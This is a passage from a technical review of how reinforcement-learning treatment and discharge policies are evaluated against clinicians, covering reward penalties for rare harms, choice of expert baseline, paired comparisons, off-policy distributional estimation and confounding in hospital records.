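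*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) infers preferences from hospital discharge summaries that doctors had already written. A language model read the summaries and rated each patient's course from 1 to 5, and a second program learned a reward that gave higher totals to the better-rated courses. On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). Treatment close to the policy trained on this reward was associated with faster recovery and lower doses, while the association with mortality was about the same as for policies trained on survival.

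This method has two serious weaknesses in handling wrongful discharge. Doctors write the summary when the patient leaves, so it can't include a death at home the following week, and a wrongly discharged patient could have the top rating. Tan and colleagues also cut off the lowest and highest 1% of rewards and rescaled the rest to between −1 and 1, which makes training more stable but removes any large penalty for a rare event.

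Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from what clinicians do. In the running example, an expert who could have discharged patients on day 1 but waited until day 3 acts as if P were at least 10.9. If waiting until day 5 would have reduced the error rate to 0.1%, not waiting implies that P is also at most 88. This range is wide, and it holds only if the expert knew the error rates and chose well. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* warns that the method assumes recorded decisions were optimal, when they may not have been. Doctors may also have kept patients because no ward bed was free.

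A hospital can use an inferred penalty to see what its present practice implies, which is useful if the figure surprises the staff. But an inferred penalty is a bad basis for comparing the learned policy with the same expert. The expert ranks first under every penalty between 10.9 and 88 because the calculation assumes that the expert was right.

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) require less of clinicians' decisions. They accept a reward if the resulting policy's value is reasonably close to that of recorded care and can be estimated fairly confidently from the records. If a proposed reward fails either test, their algorithm searches for the nearest reward that passes both.

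Prasad and colleagues applied this to the decision to take patients off a ventilator, using 6,883 admissions. The reward had weights for three penalties: long ventilation, reinserting the breathing tube, and abnormal measurements while off the ventilator. Starting from a reward that penalized only long ventilation, the algorithm moved to weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. The effective sample size rose from 2.0 to 13.3, still far too small to evaluate a policy. The rewards that passed both tests mostly put a large weight on abnormal measurements, and so favoured keeping patients on the ventilator. Prasad and colleagues note that this may reflect a bias in clinicians' behaviour.

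Their reward does handle delay well. With γ = 0.9 and hourly steps, a penalty applied a day later would count for only 8% of its full value. They instead apply the penalty for a failed removal while the patient is still off the ventilator, close to the decision that caused the failure. A discharge reward could do the same by applying the penalty for a later death on the day of discharge.

A penalty chosen by restricting rewards in this way may be testable on the available records without being correct. The correct penalty might produce a policy so unlike current practice that the records can't be used to evaluate it. Prasad and colleagues also used only patients who were eventually discharged successfully, so they could not have learned from their data how heavily to penalize a death.

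The remaining option is to report results over a range of penalties. For two finished policies this takes very little work, because each policy's average is linear in P. In the running example, the learned policy's average is 0.9405 − 0.0095P and the expert's is 0.8557 − 0.0017P. With those four numbers, readers can calculate both averages for any penalty and find the break-even point.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a large scale in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. Using 1,118 admissions of patients with covid-19, they trained policies for ventilator settings under six weightings of short-term gas exchange against a final reward, then scored each policy under the other five as well. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well under their own weighting, but 44% of these did poorly when the weighting changed. Testing with a single reward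 would not have revealed this. The final reward combined death, length of stay and discharge destination, but they varied only its total weight, so they didn't test how the results depend on the penalty for death relative to the penalty for a longer stay.

Scoring a finished policy under several penalties shows whether it remains better than the expert when readers disagree about the penalty. Lejarza and colleagues instead trained a new policy for each penalty, which shows what care a hospital would get by choosing a different one. Each comparison with the expert then involves a different learned policy.

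Reporting a range of penalties limits what a study can claim, though it doesn't determine which penalty is right. If clinicians and patients consider anything from 15 to 100 reasonable, the expert in the running example has the higher average throughout, and they don't need to agree on a number. If their range is 5 to 20, the averages can't be used to rank the two policies until someone decides whether preventing one wrongful discharge is worth 250 days in hospital.

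## Who the expert is, and what makes the comparison fair

The break-even penalty of 10.9 in the running example holds only against an expert who discharges everyone on day 3. Suppose the hospital also has a written guideline that keeps every patient until day 5 and has a wrongful-discharge rate of 0.1%. At P = 10 the guideline averages 0.765. The learned policy beats the guideline by 0.080 but the expert by only 0.007, and the break-even penalty against the guideline rises to 19.2. The learned policy makes as many errors as before and looks better only because the baseline discharges patients later.

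### Recorded clinicians

The returns of recorded clinicians have a great advantage over every other baseline because they come from what happened to real patients. They reflect the clinicians' mistakes and their patients' bad luck, but also outcomes that had little to do with the decisions under study. For example, a man with lung cancer in Ji and colleagues' study had agreed to stop aggressive treatment. Counting his death against the clinicians and his simulated survival in favour of the policy makes the policy look better than it is.

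Records also pool the decisions of many doctors, so they may reflect several distinct styles of practice instead of one expert policy (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*). Suppose four fifths of a hospital's doctors wrongly discharge 0.1% of their patients and the rest wrongly discharge 0.6%, with similar patients and equal workloads. The recorded rate is then 0.2%. A learned policy with a rate of 0.15% would beat this "expert" but do worse than four fifths of the doctors.

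### When only one side's returns are real

Nobody has treated patients with the learned policy, so researchers who use recorded clinicians as the expert usually compare the clinicians' observed returns with modelled returns for the policy. This can be a fair comparison of averages if the model is accurate, but it is often unfair for the tail of the distribution, because many models predict the average return of patients who look alike.

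In the running example, suppose the model can't tell which patients will turn out to be unfit to leave. It then predicts the same return for everyone under a given policy, and the worst 1% of its predictions look like all the rest:

| CVaR at 1%, with P = 10 | Learned policy | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| From patients' actual returns | −9.5 | −1.03 |
| From the model's prediction for each patient | 0.846 | 0.839 |

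A researcher who compared the expert's real returns (−1.03) with the learned policy's predicted returns (0.846) would conclude that the learned policy is far safer, although its true figure is −9.5. The expert's own predicted returns would also look far safer than its real returns.

The variance of returns shows what has gone missing:

Var(G) = Var(E[G | s]) + E[Var(G | s)]

Here s is the patient's starting state. The first term is the variance of the predictions. The second is the spread of outcomes among patients with the same starting state, which can be nearly all of the variance when the error is rare. A better risk model would capture only part of that spread. If the model could identify the tenth of patients who carried all the risk, each would have a 10% chance of a wrongful discharge and a predicted return of 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 10) = −0.095. That would be the lowest value on the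 plot, but only one hundredth of the loss from an actual wrongful discharge.

One remedy is to simulate a single course for each patient and keep its return, which includes the effect of chance. Lejarza and colleagues could have plotted their 100 simulated costs per patient instead of averaging them. Simulating the clinicians' own policy in the model also helps. Any gap between that policy's modelled and observed returns is the model's error, and readers can compare the learned policy's lead with that error.

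### A model that imitates clinicians

To evaluate clinicians in a simulator, researchers need a policy that acts as clinicians would in states the records don't contain. They usually train a model to predict the recorded action from the patient's state, a method called behavioural cloning. The clone's returns are modelled in the same way as the learned policy's, which removes the asymmetry, but they aren't the returns of any real doctor.

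A clone that averages several doctors can make errors that none of them would make. Suppose one ward team scans every patient and discharges those with a clear scan the same day, while another team skips the scan and watches patients for two more days. Each team is wrong for 0.2% of patients. A clone that predicts the two decisions separately, at 50% each, skips the scan and discharges the same day for a quarter of patients. If 1% of those discharges are wrongful and the error rate elsewhere is still 0.2%, the clone is wrong for 0.4% of patients. A learned policy with a 0.3% error rate would then look better than the expert baseline despite being worse than both teams. A clone can also make fewer errors than the doctors it imitates, because always picking the most common action leaves out individual doctors' lapses.

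The clinician baseline in *ALPACA*, the Alzheimer's simulator, predicts at each visit whether a clinician would prescribe each of 17 classes of treatment (one of them "no medication"). It gets 91% of the individual predictions right but reproduces the full combination in only 19.9% of cases. If its errors in the 17 classes were independent, it would get them all right in 0.91¹⁷, or about 20%, of cases. So the baseline probably captures how often clinicians use each drug much better than which drugs they use together. It also prescribes the rarer drugs too seldom.

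Each policy started from the same 1,000 simulated patients and chose treatments every six months for up to 11 years:

| Policy | Average total reward | Average reward per step | Final memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medication | −17.81 | −0.95 | −1.53 |
| Simple rule based on guidelines | −15.10 | −0.79 | −1.42 |
| Clone of clinicians | −13.72 | −0.73 | −1.36 |
| Best learned policy | 3.38 | 0.27 | −0.46 |

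The reward is proportional to the change in a memory score, at about 24 units of reward per point. The clone's −13.72 corresponds to a loss of about 0.6 points, and the best learned policy's 3.38 corresponds to a gain of about 0.14. Existing Alzheimer's drugs at best slow the decline, so an average improvement over several years is hard to believe and casts doubt on the simulator.

Several features of the simulator also hide severe declines. The reward for one step can't go below −10, so all drops of more than 0.42 points in six months get the same reward. The disease model was trained to minimize squared error, which favours average courses over sudden declines. And an episode ends, with a reward of zero for that step, as soon as any measurement leaves the normal range of the training data. Dividing total reward by reward per step suggests that episodes lasted about 19 steps under the clone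 but only 12 or 13 under the best learned policy. If the learned policy's patients had declined at the clone's rate for the missing steps, its total reward would have been about −1, still far above the clone's. Early endings therefore don't explain the difference in averages, but they may well have removed the learned policy's worst outcomes. They also mean that the final memory scores come from different points in the disease.

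### A written guideline

A guideline's returns show what would happen if doctors always followed it. In practice, doctors make exceptions, many of them for patients whom the guideline would harm. Chen and colleagues call guidelines a starting point from which practice often departs, so they score treatment plans against oncologists' documented decisions.

The rule in *ALPACA* prescribes nothing until the memory score falls below −0.1, and then only an Alzheimer's drug. A doctor who followed guidelines would still treat the patient's high blood pressure. The rule scores 1.4 below the clone, so a study that used it as the only expert would report a larger lead for every learned policy.

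In *DeepEN*, the 2025 study of tube feeding, the learned policy's estimated mortality is 4.0 percentage points below the clinicians' and 6.4 below the guideline's, so the benefit looks 60% larger when the guideline is the baseline. Probably few if any patients in the records received exactly what the guideline prescribes at every step, so the guideline's figure, like the learned policy's, is an estimate for a treatment policy that the hospital did not follow.

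### Clinicians in the same simulator

Asking doctors to handle the same simulated cases avoids most of these problems. Their returns come from real decisions by identifiable people who have the same information as the learned policy and are scored the same way. But this is expensive, and few studies do it. The Auto-ALS comparison, for instance, had no clinicians.

Chen and colleagues did, with four oncologists. They turned the records of 950 patients with colon cancer into cases that begin with a one-line summary. A doctor or program has five turns to ask for further details and recommend a first treatment. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, then scores the information gathered, the treatment and the reasoning from 0 to 5 each, by comparison with what the patient's own oncologist documented. The overall score is the total divided by 15, less 0.4 if there is no recommendation by the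 end (and less 0.2 for badly formatted requests). On 34 cases the averages were:

| | Overall score | Treatment (0–5) | Share of cases with a recommendation | Requests per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 0.573 | 2.91 | 100% | 9.4 |
| Better of two trained models | 0.600 | 3.38 | 98% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 | 2.95 | 87% | 37.8 |

The trained model's lead over the oncologists is 0.027. If the oncologists' scores vary from case to case as much as the model's do, the standard error of that difference is about 0.03, so Chen and colleagues are right to call the result only suggestive.

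The scoring also favours the trained model. An oncologist who recommends a different but reasonable treatment loses points for disagreeing with a colleague, and the average of 2.91 out of 5 suggests that this happened often. The model was trained on 665 other patients from the same hospital, with the same judge, but the paper describes no comparable practice for the oncologists.

GPT-5.2 scores lower only because it runs out of turns. Without the deduction for missing recommendations, it would average 0.595, above the oncologists and close to the trained model's 0.608. Whether GPT-5.2 scores better or worse than the oncologists therefore depends on the 0.4 penalty the researchers chose.

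The paper doesn't give the spread of the oncologists' scores. Each oncologist did a case once, while each model's score is the average of three attempts. Averaging makes a model's worst scores less extreme, so the models would look more consistent than the oncologists even if single attempts varied equally. A fair comparison of the tails would need new runs or the unaveraged scores.

### Case mix

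Doctors' results also depend on which patients they see. A senior doctor who takes the hardest cases may have more wrongful discharges than a junior colleague and still be the better judge of who can leave.

Chen and colleagues' data suggest how large this effect can be. They grouped the test patients by treating oncologist and scored the same trained model on the three largest groups, where it averaged 0.627, 0.550 and 0.644. Since the model didn't change, the range of 0.094 must come from the patients, from how their oncologists documented decisions, or from chance. That range is more than three times the model's lead over the four oncologists. Scoring a doctor and another policy on different patients could easily produce a difference that large even if they were equally skilled.

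Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patient groups, such as age and severity, by comparing similar patients or reweighting one group to resemble the other. Adjustment can't remove unrecorded differences, but giving every policy the same cases removes both kinds.

### Pairing patients

Using the same cases also shows which patients each policy harms. Suppose four simulated patients go through both policies, with no discounting:

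| Patient | Return under the expert | Return under the learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −10 | −11 |
| 2 | −10 | +1 | +11 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Both policies have three returns of +1 and one of −10, so their averages, quantiles and CVaRs are all equal. But the learned policy harms patient 1, whom the expert would have sent home safely, and spares patient 2. A hospital would want to know whether the newly harmed patients had something in common, such as living alone or having kidney disease.

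The paired difference for patient i is

D_i = G_i(learned) − G_i(expert)

The average per-patient difference equals the difference between the two policies' averages, which here is zero. The distribution of these differences also shows how many patients do worse after the change, and by how much. The significance test in *ALPACA* uses such paired outcomes, but the paper doesn't count the patients who did worse under a learned policy than under the clone.

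Chen and colleagues do report paired differences, between the trained model and GPT-5.2:

| Patients of | Number | Average difference (95% interval) | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist A | 47 | 0.100 (0.036 to 0.169) | 0.067 |
| Oncologist B | 33 | 0.063 (−0.015 to 0.149) | 0.044 |
| Oncologist C | 23 | 0.096 (−0.002 to 0.210) | 0.044 |

Each average is higher than the median because a minority of patients have large gains. These may be cases in which GPT-5.2 made no recommendation and lost 0.4. GPT-5.2 is both the comparator in the table and the judge. Oncologists A, B and C only define the groups.

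For a fair comparison, each pair of runs needs the same chance events as well as the same starting state. Suppose a policy wrongly discharges 1% of patients at random. If a researcher ran it twice on the same patients, with fresh chance events each time, the second run would appear to harm 0.99% of them and help another 0.99%. Researchers can reduce these false differences by reusing the same random numbers in both runs, and can measure them by running the expert twice with different random numbers.

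No one can observe a real patient's return under both the learned policy and the expert. A randomized trial gives the distribution of returns under each, but doesn't link them patient by patient. When a harm is rare, though, its rates under the two narrow the range of possible pairings. In the running example, the learned policy must wrongly discharge between 8 and 10 patients per thousand whom the expert would have discharged safely, and can spare at most 2 whom the expert would have discharged wrongly.

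We come closer to seeing both outcomes when an actor can repeat the case. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had psychiatrists play the same patient twice, once with a language model trained on simulated interviews and once with the untrained version. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model scored higher in 46 of 60 pairs.

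They then repeated the 60 scenarios with simulated patients and an automated grader. The trained model again did better on average, but its gains in individual scenarios barely correlated with those in the human study (0.09, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.35). Different psychiatrists graded the two halves of each pair, which adds noise, but the correlation was still only 0.14 when the automated grader scored both the human and the simulated patients. Paired differences from a simulator may therefore be wrong about which patients benefit, even when the simulator correctly identifies the better policy.

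### Studies with no expert baseline

Schmidgall and colleagues compared their trained model with the untrained model, given the same instructions. Psychiatrists played patients and graded transcripts, but none conducted an interview for comparison, which the paper lists among its limitations. The untrained model was also a weak baseline. It typically ended the interview after 8 turns, while the trained model took 60.

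*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used the same design for general medical consultations. In a blind comparison of 97 pairs of consultations, physicians preferred the trained model in 87.6%. In both studies, the doctors were choosing between two AI models, so the results don't show that they preferred AI to a human doctor.

Both papers report severe errors separately from average scores, using simulated patients who hide or play down danger signs. Under-triage, or recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, is the closest of these errors to a wrongful discharge.

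| Study | Error | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues, 200 cases | Missed danger sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| | Unsafe treatment or action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| | Under-triage | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Schmidgall and colleagues, 256 cases | Missed danger sign | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| | Unsafe treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| | Under-triage | 30.5% | 12.9% |

In the 200 cases from Liévin and colleagues, the average score for managing the patient rose from 3.94 to 4.51 out of 5, while under-triage went from 8 cases to 9. The average did not show that this error had not improved. Training subtracted 3 points for under-triage in cases of this kind, as much as the whole clinical score was worth. But it capped total deductions at 3, so a second grave error in the same consultation added no further penalty.

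Schmidgall and colleagues found that under-triage fell sharply, to 33 of 256 cases (12.9%). They designed these cases to provoke errors, so the result is weak evidence about the rate among ordinary patients. No psychiatrist attempted the cases, so an expert's rate could be higher or lower.

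## Whether past records can show a new policy's worst outcomes

Before a hospital lets a learned policy discharge patients, its main evidence usually comes from off-policy evaluation on the records of patients whom clinicians discharged. Most methods estimate the average return, but several recent ones estimate the whole return distribution, which should include the worst outcomes. Whether they can estimate the risk of a harm as rare as wrongful discharge depends on how often clinicians acted as the policy would, and why.

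### Reweighting patients instead of returns

Write β for the clinicians' policy, π for the new one, and h for one patient's complete course, with every state, action and reward. Under π, the share of patients with a return of x or less is the total probability of all the courses with such a return:

F(x) = Σ Pr_π(h) × 1{G(h) ≤ x}

The sum runs over all possible courses, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded courses happened under β, so we multiply and divide each term by the course's probability under β:

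F(x) = Σ Pr_β(h) × ρ(h) × 1{G(h) ≤ x}, with ρ(h) = Pr_π(h) / Pr_β(h)

Here ρ is the importance weight. A course's probability is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the patient's responses to them. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel, so ρ is the product, over all steps, of π(a | s)/β(a | s). With n recorded patients, the estimate is

F̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ ρᵢ × 1{Gᵢ ≤ x}

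Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) proposed this estimate in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* and proved that it is unbiased and approaches the true distribution as the number of records grows. It uses the weight to set how many patients each record represents and leaves the return unchanged. The older approach multiplies each patient's return by the weight and averages the results. Both give the same average, but only the new estimate gives the right distribution, because the older approach changes the returns themselves.

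Suppose that doctors discharge half their patients on day 1 and half on day 3, choosing at random, and that the learned policy of the running example discharges everyone on day 1. Patients who left on day 1 then have a weight of 2, and the rest have a weight of 0. With P at 10 and a very large number of records, the two approaches give:

| Measure | Weighted patients (correct) | Weighted returns |
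|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 5% quantile | 0.95 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | −1.14 | −1.9 |
| Worst value | −9.5 | −19 |

No patient had a return of −19 or 0. Doubling a wrongly discharged patient's return corrects the average for the missing patients, but it produces a return that no patient had.

One small problem with weighting patients is that the weights may add up to more than n, which makes the estimated distribution rise above 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n prevents this but introduces some bias. Another is that quantiles and CVaR calculated from F̂ can be biased even though F̂ itself is not.

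### One band for every measure

Chandak and colleagues also put limits on the error. They calculate a confidence interval for F at each of several values of x, dividing the permitted probability of error among the intervals. For example, ten 99.5% intervals give 95% confidence overall. Since F never falls as x rises, the intervals also limit F between those values. Together they form a band that contains the entire true distribution with the stated confidence.

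The lower limit for any measure is then its value under the least favourable distribution that fits inside the band. For the average, quantiles and CVaR, this distribution is the band's upper edge, which puts as many patients as possible at low returns. Because all these limits come from one band, they hold simultaneously, so a reported limit remains valid even if a researcher tries several levels of CVaR and reports the most flattering one.

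Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a simulated recommendation system and a navigation task. Limits on CVaR and variance needed more data to narrow than limits on the median, as expected for measures that depend on the tail. Bootstrapping gave much tighter limits, but without the guarantee.

They also allow for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the records. If the two distributions of returns differ by at most ε at any point, widening the band by ε on each side keeps the guarantee. For a rare harm, this allowance can be large relative to the harm's rate. An ε of one percentage point is a modest difference between hospitals, but it is as large as the learned policy's rate of wrongful discharge.

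### When few records match

Any estimate of this kind needs overlap between the two policies, and the running example has none. The expert discharges everyone on day 3, so every record has a weight of zero under the learned policy, which discharges on day 1. Reweighting the expert's records therefore cannot provide any information about the learned policy's errors.

Partial overlap disappears quickly as decisions accumulate. As Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, point out, a single disagreement with a policy that allows only one action per state gives the whole record a weight of zero, even if the clinician agreed with it at every other step. If clinicians agree with the policy on 80% of decisions, independently each time, the share of 20-decision records that match throughout is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The table assumes 10,000 records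 and a true wrongful-discharge rate of 1% under the new policy:

| Agreement per decision | Records that match throughout | Expected wrongful discharges among them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,585 | 36 |
| 90% | 1,216 | 12 |
| 80% | 115 | about 1 |

In the last row, each matching record stands for 87 patients, so the estimated rate can be 0, 0.87% or 1.73%, but nothing in between. About 31% of the time, the 115 records would contain no wrongful discharges, and the policy would appear never to make one.

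With so few records, the counting method also matters. Huang and colleagues compare two estimates of F. The first adds up the weights of patients with returns at or below x, and the second adds up the weights of everyone else and subtracts the total from 1. The two agree when the weights add up to n, but here the number of matching records varies by chance by about 11 in either direction. This gives the second estimate an error of about nine percentage points, which makes it useless for a harm with a rate of 1%. Researchers should therefore count the harmed patients directly.

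Real agreement is unlikely to be independent or even. Suppose that clinicians agree with the policy on 95% of decisions for the healthier half of patients and on 60% for the sicker half. About 1,790 of the 10,000 records then match throughout, far more than 115, but the expected number from the sicker half is only 0.2. The records therefore probably can't show how the policy would affect the patients most likely to come to harm.

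Huang and colleagues also proved a limit that no cleverer method can get around. In the least favourable case, and with enough records, the expected error in CVaR is at least

c × (D/α) × √(E[ρ²]/n)

where c is a constant, D is the range of possible returns, α is the share of patients in the tail, and E[ρ²] is the average squared weight under the clinicians' policy. For the 80% example, E[ρ²] is 87, so 10,000 records are worth 115. Setting α to 1 gives the limit for the average. At α = 5%, the limit is 20 times as large, and getting it back down to the same size would take 400 times as many records.

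The factor of 20 is worse than the √20 calculated earlier for directly observed returns. It applies when the largest weights fall on the patients with the worst returns, which could easily happen in a hospital if the policy departs from usual practice mainly for the sickest patients.

### Fitting the distribution with a model

A model of how patients respond to treatment can fill some of the gaps in past records. Huang and colleagues start with the model's prediction of the return distribution and correct it at each step with the weighted difference between the prediction and what was recorded. In a navigation task and a diabetes simulator, both with 200 steps, this "doubly robust" estimate had lower error than importance weighting alone, including when estimating the average of the worst quarter of returns.

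The correction reduces the variance that comes from clinicians' choice of actions, but not the variance that comes from what happens to patients afterwards. If wrongful discharges are mostly unpredictable, much of the uncertainty about their rate comes from what happens afterwards. A tail made up of a quarter of all returns is also much larger than one made up of the 1% of patients who are wrongly discharged.

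Other methods don't use the weights. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) from average returns to distributions. The method starts with a guess at the return distribution for every state and action. For each recorded step, it applies the distributional Bellman equation, which multiplies the next state's returns by γ and adds the reward. It then fits a new set of distributions to the results and repeats.

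Choosing how to measure the fit is difficult. Each repetition of the calculation must bring any two estimates of the return distribution closer together, which rules out some common distances. Total variation distance, for example, is at its maximum for any two different fixed returns, however close they are, so multiplying both by γ doesn't reduce it. The best fit must also be the true distribution, even though each record shows only one outcome, and a small fitting error must guarantee a small error in the result.

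Wasserstein distance passes the first of these tests but can fail the second. Suppose 100 patients look identical at discharge, and 99 have a return of +1 while one, who was wrongly discharged, has −10. If the algorithm fits a distribution by minimizing its average absolute difference from each single outcome, the best fit is a return of +1 for everyone, which omits the wrongful discharge. Minimizing the squared Cramér distance instead gives the average of the 100 recorded outcomes' cumulative distributions, which keeps a 1% probability of −10.

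Even so, leaving out the rare harm raises the average squared Cramér distance only from 0.109 to 0.110. For a flexible model fitted to a few thousand noisy records, a difference of 1% could easily be too small to make it include the harm.

Hong and colleagues tested their methods on simulated control problems and Atari games, not on patients. But many of their methods can handle returns with several components, which could be very useful in a hospital. A researcher could estimate the ordinary reward and the number of wrongful discharges together, without first choosing a penalty to combine them.

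Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, use a neural network that takes a state, an action and a quantile level between 0 and 1, and outputs the return at that level. For each recorded step, the algorithm draws a random level and uses the current network to generate a possible return from the next state onwards. It multiplies this return by γ, adds the recorded reward, and trains the network to predict quantiles of the resulting values. Because the level is an input, the network isn't limited to a fixed set of quantiles and can in principle represent a harm that affects only 0.2% of patients.

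They prove that, with more data, the error in the whole distribution shrinks as fast as the best known rate for the average alone. This result depends on assumptions that matter here. One is coverage, meaning that a model that fits the recorded states and actions well must also fit those the new policy would produce. Another is that the network can approximate the distributions that arise at every round of fitting.

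A third assumption is that the training loss rises sharply enough when a quantile is wrong, which holds if returns are reasonably dense around every quantile. If a patient's only possible returns are +1 and −10, the loss barely changes when the network gets their probabilities wrong. When −10 has a probability of 1%, omitting it altogether raises the loss by about 1%, as with the Cramér distance. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rate of a rare, severe harm.

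Kuang and colleagues tested the effect of overlap on CartPole, a standard problem in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They used 1,000 runs of the target policy to establish the true distribution. When all the training data came from that policy, the estimated quantiles matched the true ones well. The error grew as they replaced 20%, 40% and then 60% of the policy's actions with random ones, but more data reduced it in every case.

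They then applied the method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, comparing a learned policy with random dosing, constant high doses and constant low doses. Their method gave the learned policy the highest value and separated it from the others more clearly than standard methods did. They took this as evidence of accuracy, but nobody knows the true values of these policies, so the clear separation could be wrong. The box plots show estimated average values over 500 resamples of the test patients. Although the method was designed to estimate the whole distribution, the sepsis results include only these averages and no estimate of how the worst-off patients would fare.

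### The sceptics' case

Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that a policy can look better than it is because of how researchers summarize a patient's history, the high variance of the estimates, or confounding. Confounding occurs when the analysis doesn't account for something that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

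The policy mentioned earlier, which withholds treatment, shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose that clinicians treat 980 of 1,000 critically ill patients, of whom 392 die. They leave the other 20 untreated because they can see at the bedside that these patients are already recovering, and one dies. If the records don't show who was recovering, evaluating a policy of treating nobody gives the 980 treated patients a weight of zero and each of the 20 untreated patients a weight of 50. The policy's estimated mortality is then 5%, against 39% under the clinicians, and the tail of its estimated reward distribution also looks better.

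Discharge decisions are especially prone to this error because doctors try to send home the patients who are fit to go. Suppose a group of patients look identical in the database, but a doctor can see that 10% are frail. A policy that discharges them all on day 1 is wrong for 9.1% of the frail patients and 0.1% of the others. Its overall error rate is therefore 1%, the same as the learned policy's in the running example.

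Doctors in this hospital discharge half of the steady patients on day 1, but only 5% of the frail ones. Of these day-1 discharges, 0.2% were wrongful. The database doesn't show which patients are frail, so every day-1 discharge gets the same weight, and the estimate for the learned policy is also 0.2%. The policy therefore appears as safe as the running example's expert while discharging patients two days earlier, but its real error rate is five times as high. More records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

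Chandak and colleagues show that their estimate can work despite hidden factors like frailty if the records contain the probability with which each action was chosen. In this example, weights of 2 for steady patients and 20 for frail ones would recover the true 1%. An automated system can store those probabilities, but a doctor doesn't write down that there was a 5% chance of sending a patient home. Researchers using hospital records therefore have to estimate the probabilities from the same records, which omit frailty.

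Small errors in these probabilities also multiply across decisions. If the estimated ratio is 10% too high at each of 20 decisions, the final weight is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times its correct value. Weighting also can't make up for leaving patients out of the analysis. The discharge study, for example, excluded patients who died in hospital from its main comparison.

### A gain that came and went with the reward

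Such errors can easily produce a promising result, as a study of stroke treatment shows. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 Korean hospitals since 2018. The learned policies chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin, in the acute phase and again at discharge. The outcome was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

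Rhee tried 14 rewards. The main ones gave these differences in average value between the learned policy and the physicians, estimated by FQE:

| Reward | Estimated gain (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, based on disability | 0.0069 (0.0001 to 0.014) | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 (0.006 to 0.014) | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with a prediction at admission | 0.0033 (−0.001 to 0.008) | 0.132 |
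| Disability and early deterioration both compared with predictions | 0.0025 (−0.002 to 0.007) | 0.291 |

The predictions came from a model that used only information from before treatment. Rhee concludes that the apparent gain arose because the reward encoded how ill patients were on arrival, and calls this "reward-embedded confounding". The same happened with disability after a year, where a gain of 0.0133 became −0.0004. The gains were also tiny. The largest at three months equals 0.06 of a point of disability, since one point is worth 0.167 on this scale.

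The warning is sound, and the study clearly shows that the gain was fragile, but it doesn't show that severity alone produced the gain. The prediction at admission is fixed before either policy acts, so subtracting it changes every policy's average by the same amount and can't change the true difference between two given policies. Any change in the estimated difference must come from error in the fitted model, a different learned policy under each reward, or some other change in the reward. The reward did change in another way, because the adjusted version dropped the standard version's extra penalty for death and its bonus for little or no disability. Rhee also estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of any real treatment effect.

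Rhee compared only averages, but adjusting for severity affects the tail differently. Without adjustment, the worst 5% of returns belong mostly to patients who were very ill when they arrived, whatever the policy did. After adjustment, they belong to patients who did much worse than expected, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know about harm.

Overlap was poor in this study even with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21%, equivalent to about 94 of the 44,894 patients. Rhee therefore relied on FQE, as many researchers do when importance weighting fails. FQE produces an estimate even for actions that clinicians never took.

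### Testing the estimates against results

The best check on an off-policy estimate is to run the policy and observe the results. Thomas Frost, Hrisheekesh Vaidya and Steve Harris did this with simulated patients in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They studied the practice of grouping records into fixed periods, such as four hours, before training a policy.

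In real records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, doctors typically raised the dose about 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. Standard processing divides such records into time periods. When the reading and the dose increase fall in the same period, the dose looks like a response to the previous period's glucose, and the high reading looks like a result of the dose. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs of readings and dose increases. Averaging within periods also hid many episodes of dangerously low or high glucose, which a study of worst outcomes needs.

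Frost and colleagues then trained policies on records from a diabetes simulator in which the time between decisions varied from 10 minutes to two hours. For policies trained on data grouped into two-hour or four-hour periods, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. These policies either matched the simulated clinician that had generated the data or did worse, and all those trained on four-hour periods did worse. With the unprocessed records, the predictions were reasonably accurate and two of the three algorithms beat the simulated clinician.

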